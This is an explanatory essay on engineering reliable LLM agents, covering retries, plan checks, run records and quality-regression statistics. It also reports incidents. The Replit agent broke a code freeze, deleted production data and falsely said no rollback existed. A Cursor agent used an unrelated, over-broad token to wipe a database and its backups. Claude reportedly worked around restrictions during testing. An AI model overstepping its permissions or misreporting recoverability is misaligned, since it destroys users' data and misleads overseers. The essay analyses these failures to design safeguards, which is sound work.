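For example, if each of five steps has a 50 percent chance of passing on each attempt, allowing up to nine attempts per step gives a 99 percent chance of finishing all five. The formula assumes that earlier failures never lower the chance of passing.

Thompson tested 13 small models on three programming tasks, with 50 trials for each combination. When writing a template engine, the 9-billion-parameter model Yi-Coder succeeded in 56 percent of single attempts, and in 98 percent of trials when it could retry up to three times with the error messages. With four independent attempts, each with a 56 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 96 percent of the time, so the error messages may have added little beyond plain retrying. The largest reported gain, from 0 to 66 percent, is hard to interpret because a model that never succeeds on the first attempt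 needs at least one retry in every trial, but the reported average was 0.84 retries.

The more useful result comes from a second experiment, in which the model first wrote tests from a specification and then had to write a program that passed them. On a password-checking task, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 0 percent, although it had scored 100 percent on a similar task with human-written tests. The 14B version scored 14 percent. The models' tests often contained mistakes that made correct programs fail, such as requiring error messages in the wrong order when a password broke several rules.

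Lax tests would be more dangerous, because they let wrong programs through and nobody sees a failure. Thompson's remedy is to have a person review the tests before the model writes the program. Mandl and colleagues go further and keep the acceptance criteria out of the agent's reach during the run.

*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes another way to handle rejected output, in a system that answers questions about companies. Ordinary code selects the facts that may appear in an answer, and a model may then phrase it. If the model's output is invalid or the service is down, ordinary code writes the answer instead. This works well where a plain answer is acceptable, but the payment example has no such fallback because the agent's task is to write the code.

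### Checking a plan before any of it runs

A check at the end of a task suits work that an agent can do in isolation. When the agent's steps themselves have effects, or are expensive, it is better to check the plan first.

Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, propose this for scientific computing. They interviewed 18 experts in industrial research, who wanted to request calculations in plain language but still be able to repeat them exactly. In the proposed system, a user can discuss the task freely with a model, but nothing runs until the whole plan fits a schema of permitted steps and values.

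An example from materials research shows why a system needs to check the whole plan. The plan has three steps: load a dataset, train a model on some of its columns, and use that model to design a new alloy. Each request can be valid on its own even if the dataset lacks the columns named in the second step, or if the model predicts different properties from those the third step requires. Checking each tool call separately, as many services already do, misses both errors. A check of the whole plan can catch them before any computation starts, and the system can then ask the user for the missing information.

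The user can also change one thing at a time. If a researcher asks to repeat an analysis with a different validation method, the system reuses the previous plan with one changed value, so the two results are directly comparable. A system that writes new code for each request might also change other things.

The drawback is that the system can only run steps that somebody has already described in its registry. Strickland and colleagues note that the registry may not cover new research where flexibility matters most. A valid plan may also be scientifically inappropriate, and they have not yet measured how well a working system performs.

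### Does a plan check make agents steadier?

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested constraints of this kind on two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. One task was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid. The other was to classify ten contract clauses by fixed keyword rules. Both tasks had the same four stages: load the data, validate it, calculate or classify, and write a report.

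Dhage compared three set-ups. In the first, the agent chose its own tools. In the second, it had to go through the stages in a fixed order, with one permitted tool at each. Ordinary code checked each tool's output and allowed a limited number of retries. In the third, the agent also had to submit a plan before calling any tool. The plan listed each stage and its tool in a set format, and the program rejected plans that didn't match the permitted sequence.

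The table gives the share of 100 runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one.

| Task and model | No constraints | Fixed stages and tools | Plan check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The fixed stages and tools significantly improved the match in one case, made it significantly worse in two, and made no significant difference in the fourth. The plan check then removed nearly all the remaining variation, except in the loan task with Qwen, where the model failed to call a tool in two runs.

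Most of the variation was in how the agents worded their plans, so these results are weaker support for plan checks than they appear to be. In the first two set-ups, the record included the plan as free text, and a run counted as different if its plan said "Load Document" instead of "load_document". The tools, the order of the stages and the final outputs hardly varied in successful runs, even without constraints. With the plan check, the program recorded the approved list of stages and tools instead of the model's own wording. As Dhage acknowledges, this automatically removes wording as a source of measured variation.

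In the payment example's terms, the runs were already close to process-equivalent, and the measure counted differences that a sensible π would ignore. At least 97 percent of results were correct before the plan check, so there was little room for improvement. The model also had few decisions to make, because only one tool was available at each stage. An experiment that gave the agent real choices would be a better test.

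The full set-up used 15 to 17 percent fewer tokens than running without constraints. It made Qwen 14 to 25 percent faster but Gemma 41 to 47 percent slower, possibly because Gemma needed more attempts to produce a valid plan.

This is still more evidence than most such designs have. Mandl and colleagues' design is untested, as they acknowledge, and their three runs are hypothetical. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a system in which agents can propose that a task is complete, but the proposal is accepted only if it passes separate, read-only checks. The paper does not claim that the system does better than one without these checks.

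### Using the model only to write the code

Before deciding where to check a model's work, a team can ask whether the program needs a model while it runs. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write a short function once, usually 20 to 50 lines inside a tested template, and then run that function without the model. The code must pass four checks before use: a security scan, a syntax and data type check, a trial run in isolation, and a comparison of its outputs with known correct answers. If it fails one, the model gets the error message and tries again.

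In a test with Claude Opus 4.5 on 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its inputs, the method produced working code for 384. Comparing outputs with known answers revealed the 16 failures before deployment. The finished code always gave the same output for the same input, while calling the model for each request at temperature zero did so 95 percent of the time.

Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, and asking the model directly took 552 per request, so the method uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests (9,600 / 552), as long as the rules stay the same. A company that changes its rules needs new code and new checks. Trooskens and colleagues report 100 percent reliability for the code that passed, but known answers cover only some of the inputs that real users send.

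Some steps need a model every time. On 5,680 scanned invoices, fixed text patterns found only 20 percent of the key fields correctly, while a model that read each invoice found 80 percent. A mixed version, in which ordinary code controlled the process and called the model only to read fields, also found 80 percent. It was slightly better than the model alone on the individual items of each invoice, at 80.4 percent against 74.5, and typically took less than half as long.

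In another example from Trooskens and colleagues, an insurer decides whether to cover a drug for diabetes and obesity. A model extracts four facts from the patient's notes: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, the latest blood sugar measurement, the body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatment failed. Ordinary code then approves the drug for patients with diabetes, and for those with a BMI of at least 30 whose earlier treatment failed. Anyone can read the rule and see why the program approved or refused a request.

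The example also appears to contain a mistake. The specification requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, but the printed program instead checks that the blood sugar value is between 3 and 20, although the decision never uses that value. If the model misread a BMI of 25.0 as 250, this code would treat the patient as obese and could approve the drug. The BMI check may be in the extraction step, whose code the example leaves out. But a reviewer who saw only that the program "validates the model's output" could easily miss the difference.

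### Keeping a record of each run

When a customer complains that the payment system refused a lowercase account number, the team needs to find out how that version got into the program. Mandl and colleagues propose keeping a record of each accepted run:

R = (s⁻, τ, g, s⁺)

Here τ is the path the agent took, including its tool calls and edits, and g is the set of check results. The record also includes the exit conditions and the task configuration. An auditor can use it to work out why the change was accepted, without running the model again. Keeping this record is easier than achieving the bit-for-bit repeatability described in the second section, and it works with a hosted model. The team could see from the record that nobody had tested lowercase letters, but only after the fact.

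The details to record depend on the system. Strickland and colleagues would save a copy of the plan with all its values, the time, the software environment and any failures. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, the record includes the provider, the model, and whether the output passed its checks or ordinary code had to replace it. Without this last detail, a team might believe its model was working well when ordinary code was producing most of the answers.

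Many systems store a log of events and rebuild their current state by processing the log again, which works because ordinary code gives the same result each time. Srinivasan describes a failure called replay divergence, in which a model produces different results from the same log after its version or prompt changes. For example, an agent that handles contract renewals might first read a customer's email as a decision to renew, and after an update read it as a request to negotiate. To avoid this, the log should contain the model's original answer as well as the email, so that a replay can reuse that answer.

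### A second model as the checker

Some teams use a second model to approve an agent's work, particularly where no test exists. Claude Code, for example, can leave some approvals to a classifier model. The results of the exit check then vary too, and Mandl and colleagues do not settle when such a check can be reliable enough. Human reviewers also vary, but an agent can submit work to a model far more often than to a person, and each submission gives a bad change another chance to pass.

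*VReAct* (2026) describes a design that limits reliance on the second model. Ordinary code checks each result first, at almost no cost. The second model then reviews only the results that pass, and only at stages where the likely errors concern meaning. If a result is rejected, the system returns to the stage that probably caused the problem. When the retry budget runs out, the system declines to answer and reports which stage failed. This design saves money and prevents a persuasive explanation from getting a result accepted after it fails a test. However, the second model can still approve a wrong answer that passes the first check.

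In the payment example, a second model might be more useful before the run than after it. The team could have it read REQ-142 and list the questions the requirement leaves open, and the list might well include how to handle lowercase letters and spaces. If the model missed a question, the team would be no worse off, whereas a wrong approval at the exit check would put faulty code into the payment system.

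## A production database deleted by a coding agent

An exit check protects a program only if the agent has no other way to change the program. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted data from a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to make any changes.

Replit sells a "vibe coding" service, in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and Replit's agent writes the code, runs commands and publishes the app. The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts and posting about it on X.

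### What Lemkin and Replit reported

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X, according to Fortune (2025), and wrote that it "should never be possible". Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots of the agent's messages.

The agent had standing instructions, in a file called replit.md, to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze". SaaStr says the agent broke the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings next to a complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may have been about invented data.

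According to the screenshots, the agent ran `npm run db:push` during the freeze. A command with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the code, and it can remove whole tables. SaaStr reports losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

Why the agent ran the command is much less certain. When Lemkin asked, it replied that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. A language model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, so it may not match the actual cause. If the database did look empty before the command ran, either a query had failed or something had already removed the data. A database log could show which of these happened, unlike screenshots of the agent's messages.

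The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Both statements were false. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported on July 19 that it had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses database changes. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said the agent got this wrong because it lacked access to the proper internal documents.

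Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both could be true if Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature. The extent of the damage is also unclear. According to heise, the app was only a demo and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr says he spent those 100 hours building the app before the deletion. Since the rollback worked, he probably lost less than that.

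Replit had used one database for previewing, testing and running each app. Within 72 hours, by SaaStr's count, Masad announced separate development and production databases, easier restoration, agent access to the internal documents, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. Replit did not offer a way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin complained about this on July 20, and reported that the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

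### Instructions and permissions

For an agent to cause a lasting loss, it has to attempt a destructive action, the system has to allow it, and recovery has to fail:

P(lasting loss) = P(attempt) × P(allowed | attempt) × P(no recovery | deletion)

A prompt instruction affects only the first factor. It is part of the input x in p(y | x), so it makes some outputs less likely without ruling them out. Suppose an instruction reduces the chance of a destructive command from 1 in 100 sessions to 1 in 10,000. A customer with 100 sessions has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one, but a company hosting 100,000 sessions should still expect about ten.

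Writing the instruction in capitals might further reduce the chance of a destructive command, but by the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 sessions without one to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. The tester would have to repeat the test after each model update.

If the agent's database account doesn't have permission to write to the production database, the second factor is zero. Ordinary code in the database rejects every write command from that account, however the model interprets its instructions. This protection can still fail if someone misconfigures the account or the agent finds another way in, but engineers can check for both problems without predicting what the model will do.

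### Separate databases

Replit now gives the agent and the published app separate databases. Both connect through a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. The same mistaken `db:push` would now destroy test records instead of production data.

Keeping the development and production databases separate makes it harder to move changes from development to production. In the Replit forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a developer wanted to convert a free-text field into one with a fixed list of values. The existing customer records had to change at the same moment as the code, and the developer couldn't find a way to do this. According to a summary of Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, Replit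 later automated the transfer of structural changes using a deterministic tool.

Some users would rather not have separate development and production databases. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying" when an app is changing quickly. Another suggests pointing the production app back at the development database, which would recreate the arrangement that exposed Lemkin's data. Customers may undo a platform's safe default if it slows them down.

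### A token with too much power

The principle of least privilege is that each program should get only the permissions its task requires. A deletion in 2026 shows why a separate test system isn't enough without least privilege.

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which follows the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in a single command. Crane, quoted by The Daily WTF, says the agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

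The hosting company, Railway, gives a similar explanation in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make clear which kind to choose.

Railway's website delayed every such deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletion commands sent directly by a program took effect at once. The company has since applied the delay to both. It also recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

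Least privilege takes continuing work. Someone has to decide what each task needs, issue a token for it and replace the token when it expires. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops halfway and a person has to intervene. People therefore tend to choose broad tokens, so narrow ones should be the default.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with it. That claim is too strong, because an agent limited to permitted tools can still use one on the wrong project.

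### Asking a person first

A confirmation step lets the agent propose a destructive action but not carry it out alone. It helps most with actions that are sometimes necessary, such as deleting an old database, because a complete ban would block them even when they are legitimate.

However, people may stop reading the requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous. The user will see a dangerous one about every 50 days, after approving nearly 10,000 harmless ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that some programmers let Claude Code act without asking, partly to save time.

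Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and a database with years of course records when a coding agent deleted them. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud division, and wrote afterwards that letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

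A confirmation request should therefore be rare and should describe the command's effect. "Run `db:push`?" gives a user with no programming experience little reason to refuse. "Remove two tables containing 2,402 records from the live database?" would be much harder to approve by accident. Ordinary code can count the records and produce that message, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of its command.

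### Making deletion reversible

Backups and delayed deletion reduce the third factor in the formula. They also work against mistakes nobody foresaw, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too.

Backups also have drawbacks. Replit charges for storing a production database's history, which grows as the data changes. Restoring Monday's copy on Wednesday removes any orders that customers placed on Tuesday. Users may also misunderstand what a restore covers. By default, a rollback in Replit's current system leaves databases unchanged, and customers restore the production database separately.

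Recovery can be incomplete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and the backups saved only part of the data. A team should practise restoring its data before it needs to, and should never rely on an agent's word about whether recovery is possible. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged his agent's claim about recovery if he had known more about how these models behave.

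### What transactions and compensating steps can do

Conventional software also fails halfway through tasks, and engineers have several standard ways to limit the damage. These methods still work when the software includes a model, but each needs adjustment.

A transaction groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a bank's program subtracts 50 from one account and crashes before adding it to another, the database cancels the subtraction. This protects against incomplete changes, but it doesn't prevent a transaction from deleting 2,402 records if every deletion succeeds.

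Before committing a transaction, the program can count the records left after the agent's command and roll back if more than, say, 1 percent have disappeared. PostgreSQL can undo a dropped table this way, but MySQL can't because it commits the drop immediately. The program should get the model's answer before opening the transaction, since an open transaction can block other users while the model generates text.

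A transaction can't cover several companies' systems. For tasks that span them, engineers use a saga, a sequence of steps, each paired with a compensating step that reverses its effect. For example, if a travel program books a flight and then finds no hotel, it cancels the flight. If the sequence includes a model, the program has to record exactly what each step did, because a model asked afterwards how to undo its work may describe a booking it never made, just as Replit's agent described a loss that had not occurred.

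Some actions have effects that no later step can reverse. A company can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't make the recipient forget the first one. Checks on such actions have to happen before they run.

### A refund that goes out twice

Programs often repeat a request because they never received a reply. If a program sends a refund request to a payment service and the connection fails, it can't determine whether the service issued the refund. Engineers therefore attach an idempotency key to the request, an identifier that stays the same on every retry. If the service has already processed a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of issuing a second refund.

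This fails if the program derives the key from model-written text. Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp from a $120 order. The lamp cost $40 and its delivery cost $6.

1. The model reads the complaint and returns "refund $40, damaged lamp".
2. The program computes a key from the order number, the amount and the reason, and sends the request.
3. The payment service refunds $40, but the connection fails before its reply arrives.
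4. The program restarts the whole task, including the model call. This time the model includes delivery and returns "refund $46, lamp broken on arrival".
5. The new amount and reason produce a new key. The payment service treats the request as new and refunds another $46.

The customer has now received $86. Either refund would have been reasonable alone. A rule that refunds can't exceed the order's price would not catch the mistake, because $86 is less than $120.

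To prevent this, the program should create a key, such as "claim 311, refund", from the customer's claim before it calls the model. It should then save the model's answer before sending the payment request. If the connection fails, the program resends the saved $40 request with the same key, without calling the model again. If the program crashes before it saves the answer, it can safely call the model again because no money has moved.

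Saving workflow state applies the same idea to a long task. The program stores the result of each finished step, so after a crash it can continue from the last finished step. This is necessary even if the model server always returns the same output for the same prompt, because the prompt on the second attempt might include the current time or an error message.

A code freeze can also be saved state, stored by the deployment program as a setting that the agent can't change. Ordinary code can then refuse every change until a person lifts the freeze. A freeze that exists only as a sentence in the conversation works only if the model follows it every time.

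### Failure analysis at four levels

Reliability engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find weaknesses in a design. A team lists the ways a system could fail, then works out the causes and effects of each failure, how someone would notice it and what could prevent it.

Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by sorting failures into four levels. They do not analyse Lemkin's case, but their levels fit it well:

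| Level | Failure in the Replit incident | Possible warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The model invented data and made false claims about recovery | Its statements conflict with the database or the documentation | Take recovery information from the platform |
| Operating loop | After a surprising query result, the agent went on to change the database | A change follows directly after an unexpected result | Stop and ask a person |
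| Conduct | The agent acted without permission during a freeze | The target or timing is outside the agent's authority | Block the action with a check that the agent can't disable |
| Governance | Replit used one database for testing and live data, and had no enforceable freeze | A design review finds the shared database | Separate the databases and restrict access |

The governance failure was the easiest to find in advance, because a reviewer could have seen the shared database before the agent ran any commands. It also put live data at risk from the other failures. If test and live data had been in separate databases, the agent could have made all its other mistakes and lost only test records.

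Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. For hazardous tests, they also advise comparing an action's target and purpose with what the agent is authorised to do, as well as looking for suspicious commands. That advice applies here because a filter that searched for the word "delete" would have let `db:push` through.

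*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check of this kind that Anthropic uses in its own testing. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent can't override a block, but the classifier can miss an attempt, so restricted access is still needed.

### How often does this happen?

A traditional FMEA also scores how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Public incidents can't supply the score for how often a failure occurs. Pan and colleagues point out that they help classify causes but can't give a failure rate without a record of total use. Four reported deletions would mean a rate of 1 in 2,500 if agents had worked on databases in 10,000 sessions, and 1 in 25 million if they had done so in 100 million. Many deletions probably go unreported,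 especially when a backup quickly restores the data.

The reports don't show that agents are worse than people, either. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted data on the wrong server, and the company lost about six hours of database changes. Comparing agents with engineers would require knowing how many mistakes each group made and how much work it did.

Some AI companies have begun to publish more systematic reviews. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports on a July review by Anthropic that gave a total of more than 141,000 items from its cybersecurity testing. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet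 access for its internal evaluations. Test results still don't show how often such actions occur among ordinary customers, who use different tools and permissions.

Engineers can justify the easiest protections without knowing that rate. Separate databases, narrow tokens and delayed deletion are worthwhile even if an agent makes a destructive mistake only once in a million sessions, because one mistake can erase a company's records. The rate matters more for controls that take more work, such as having a person approve each change. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much such controls reduce failures in real use.

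## A fall in Claude's answer quality that was hard to detect

A model's answers can get slightly worse for weeks before anyone is sure of it. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models degraded some of the models' answers. Anthropic explained the faults in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) and said it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

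### Three overlapping faults

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From August 5, about 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent many more there, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31 (InfoQ, 2025). The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on September 18.

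The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

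The third fault was in how Claude's software selected tokens. The software normally draws each token from the most probable candidates, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. To find these candidates quickly on TPUs, Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the shortcut drop the most probable token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.97, the software might then have to choose from tokens whose probabilities added up to 0.03.

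A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024, for a token that sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, had also been hiding this bug. Engineers later traced the missing token to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and on August 26 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. That exposed the compiler bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size, the operations that ran before it and whether debugging tools were in use. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault in that model. Batch size depends on how busy a server is, so the bug may have unintentionally made quality vary with load.

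### One bad answer proves little

A wrong route, a wrong setting and a compiler bug are all ordinary software faults. In conventional software, they would often cause an error message or a wrong result that a programmer could reproduce. Here they mostly made bad answers somewhat more common. If a share w of requests meets a fault, the overall success rate is

(1 − w)p + wq

where p is the normal success rate and q is the rate among affected requests. Suppose that p is 90 percent and that a fault lowers it to 60. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, Bayes' rule gives a bad answer only a 3 percent chance of having come from the fault. With 16 percent affected, the chance is still only 43 percent.

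Thai characters in an English answer are much better evidence of a fault, because a model that is working properly hardly ever produces them. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys a change.

### Why users noticed first

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent breaks a file and then repairs it, a benchmark that scores only the final result records a success, even though a person watching would see the mistake.

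Users also had many more chances to meet a fault. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong server. This could happen even if only a small share of requests were misrouted. If each new session had a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who started 45 sessions would have a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouted session. Because of the sticky routing, later requests in that session might also go to the wrong server.

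Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. At its worst, the routing error affected 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

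Anthropic's status report *Model output quality* (2025) credits detailed reports from the community with helping the company isolate the bugs. Anthropic has since written more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they could catch a routing error. It also replaced the approximate shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

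### How many runs a small fall takes

Suppose a team runs an evaluation n times before a suspected change and n times after it, and the true success rate falls from p₁ to p₂. The measured difference varies by chance, with a standard error of

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

A test at the 5 percent level raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real fall to trigger that alarm 80 percent of the time (80 percent power), it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives

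n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 90 to 88 percent, this is 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 runs before and 3,800 after. With 500 runs each time, the team would have only a 17 percent chance of detecting the fall. Even if the system hadn't changed, two sets of 500 runs would differ by two points or more about three times in ten.

A fault that affects few requests is much harder to detect. In the table, the fault is again assumed to lower the success rate from 90 to 60 percent on the requests it affects.

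| Share of requests affected | Overall success | Runs needed before, and again after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 29 |
| 16% | 85.2% | 740 |
| 6.7% | 88% | 3,800 |
| 0.8% | 89.76% | 248,000 |

Halving the affected share roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. On these assumptions, an evaluation of ordinary size could have caught the routing error at its peak but would almost certainly have missed it in the first three weeks.

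The top row suggests that engineers could use fewer runs by testing each group of servers separately. A few dozen runs per group can reveal a badly configured group, although with many groups engineers need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. The test requests must also take separate routes, because a hundred messages in one sticky session might all reach the same server and leave the others untested.

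Counting a symptom that should never occur takes even fewer runs. If a fault puts foreign characters into 0.25 percent of answers, then by the rule of three, 1,200 answers have a 95 percent chance of including at least one with the symptom. Detecting the same fault as a fall in success from 90 to 89.75 percent would take about 229,000 runs before the fault and another 229,000 after it.

### Monitoring and paired comparisons

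A team that watches for a decline has to test repeatedly, which produces false alarms. If it runs a new test at the 5 percent level every day, it has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

Sequential methods are designed for checking data repeatedly. One of them, the cumulative sum chart, keeps a running total that never goes below zero. To watch for a fall from 90 to 88 percent, the team adds 0.182 after each failure and subtracts 0.022 after each success. These numbers are the natural logarithms of 0.12/0.10 and 0.90/0.88, so they measure how strongly a failure favours the lower success rate and a success favours the higher one. The total tends to drift back towards zero while the success rate stays at 90 percent and to climb if the rate falls to 88 percent.

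If the alarm sounds when the total passes 5, the team can expect more than 70,000 runs between false alarms and will detect the fall after about 2,000 runs on average. It would detect a fall to 60 percent in fewer than 100 runs. The team doesn't have to guess when the change happened, but it needs a good estimate of the normal rate. The chart will also sound an alarm if customers start sending harder requests.

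Paired comparisons help when both versions are available. The team runs the same cases on each and looks at the cases where the results differ. If b is the share that only the old version gets right and c the share that only the new one gets right, the number of cases needed is approximately

n = 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

If 3 percent of cases succeed only with the old version (b) and 1 percent succeed only with the new one (c), success has fallen by two points, and about 780 cases are enough to detect the fall. Each case runs twice, so the test takes about 1,600 runs instead of 7,600. This reduction depends on how consistent the system is. If results on each case vary so much that the two versions agree no more often than chance, b + c rises to nearly 20 percent and the team again needs about 3,800 cases, or 7,600 runs.

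### Later declines at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults rather than one large one. Some older hardware scored slightly worse in tests, so OpenAI removed it. In fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, answers switched language mid-sentence because of a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The team also changed its feedback tool so engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer.

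That investigation missed at least one fault. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a change, shipped on October 1, 2025, that altered the settings Codex passed to the programs it started. Nobody identified the fault until Fitch reported it on January 8, 2026. It produced no obvious error messages and appeared only in release builds with certain set-ups. OpenAI had tested every version since 0.40, including 0.43, the first one affected, but an average score can hide a fault that affects only some users' machines.

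In April 2026, Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one change, on March 4, reduced how long the model reasoned by default. Another was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in code reviews, several kinds of automated test or its own use of the product, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions.

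The third change added a prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. The company now runs broad evaluations for every change to that prompt, and it plans a more gradual release for changes that might reduce quality.

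Customers' own records can help find such problems. A blog post, *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, describes an analysis of 6,852 recorded sessions that an AI director at the chip company AMD filed on April 2, three weeks before Anthropic published its findings. The post is only partly fair in presenting the customer as having found the answer first, because Anthropic had been investigating since early March, had fixed the first two problems by April 10, and did not ship the harmful prompt until April 16.

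### What a customer of the model can do

A team that rents a model can pin its version by requesting a fixed release instead of the provider's current one. It should also keep its own prompts, settings and software libraries fixed, so it knows what has changed when results get worse. Pinning protects against planned updates until the provider retires the old version. It would not have protected anyone from the faults of August 2025, because they changed how Anthropic served its models, not which models customers requested.

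The team can also log the model named in each response. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported requesting GPT-5.6 on August 23, 2026, and finding GPT-5.5-mini named in the server's data. The product had shown no notice of a switch. Unlike one poor answer, one such mismatch is conclusive, but this check misses faults that send requests to the right model on a badly configured server.

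A regression set is the cases that a team reruns after every change. With ordinary code, any failure blocks the release, but with a model the team has to compare success rates, and a small set can reveal only large changes. About 1,000 runs each before and after a change will usually detect a fall from 90 to 86 percent, but will usually miss a fall from 90 to 88. For a few requirements, such as never revealing another customer's address, a single failure can still block a release.

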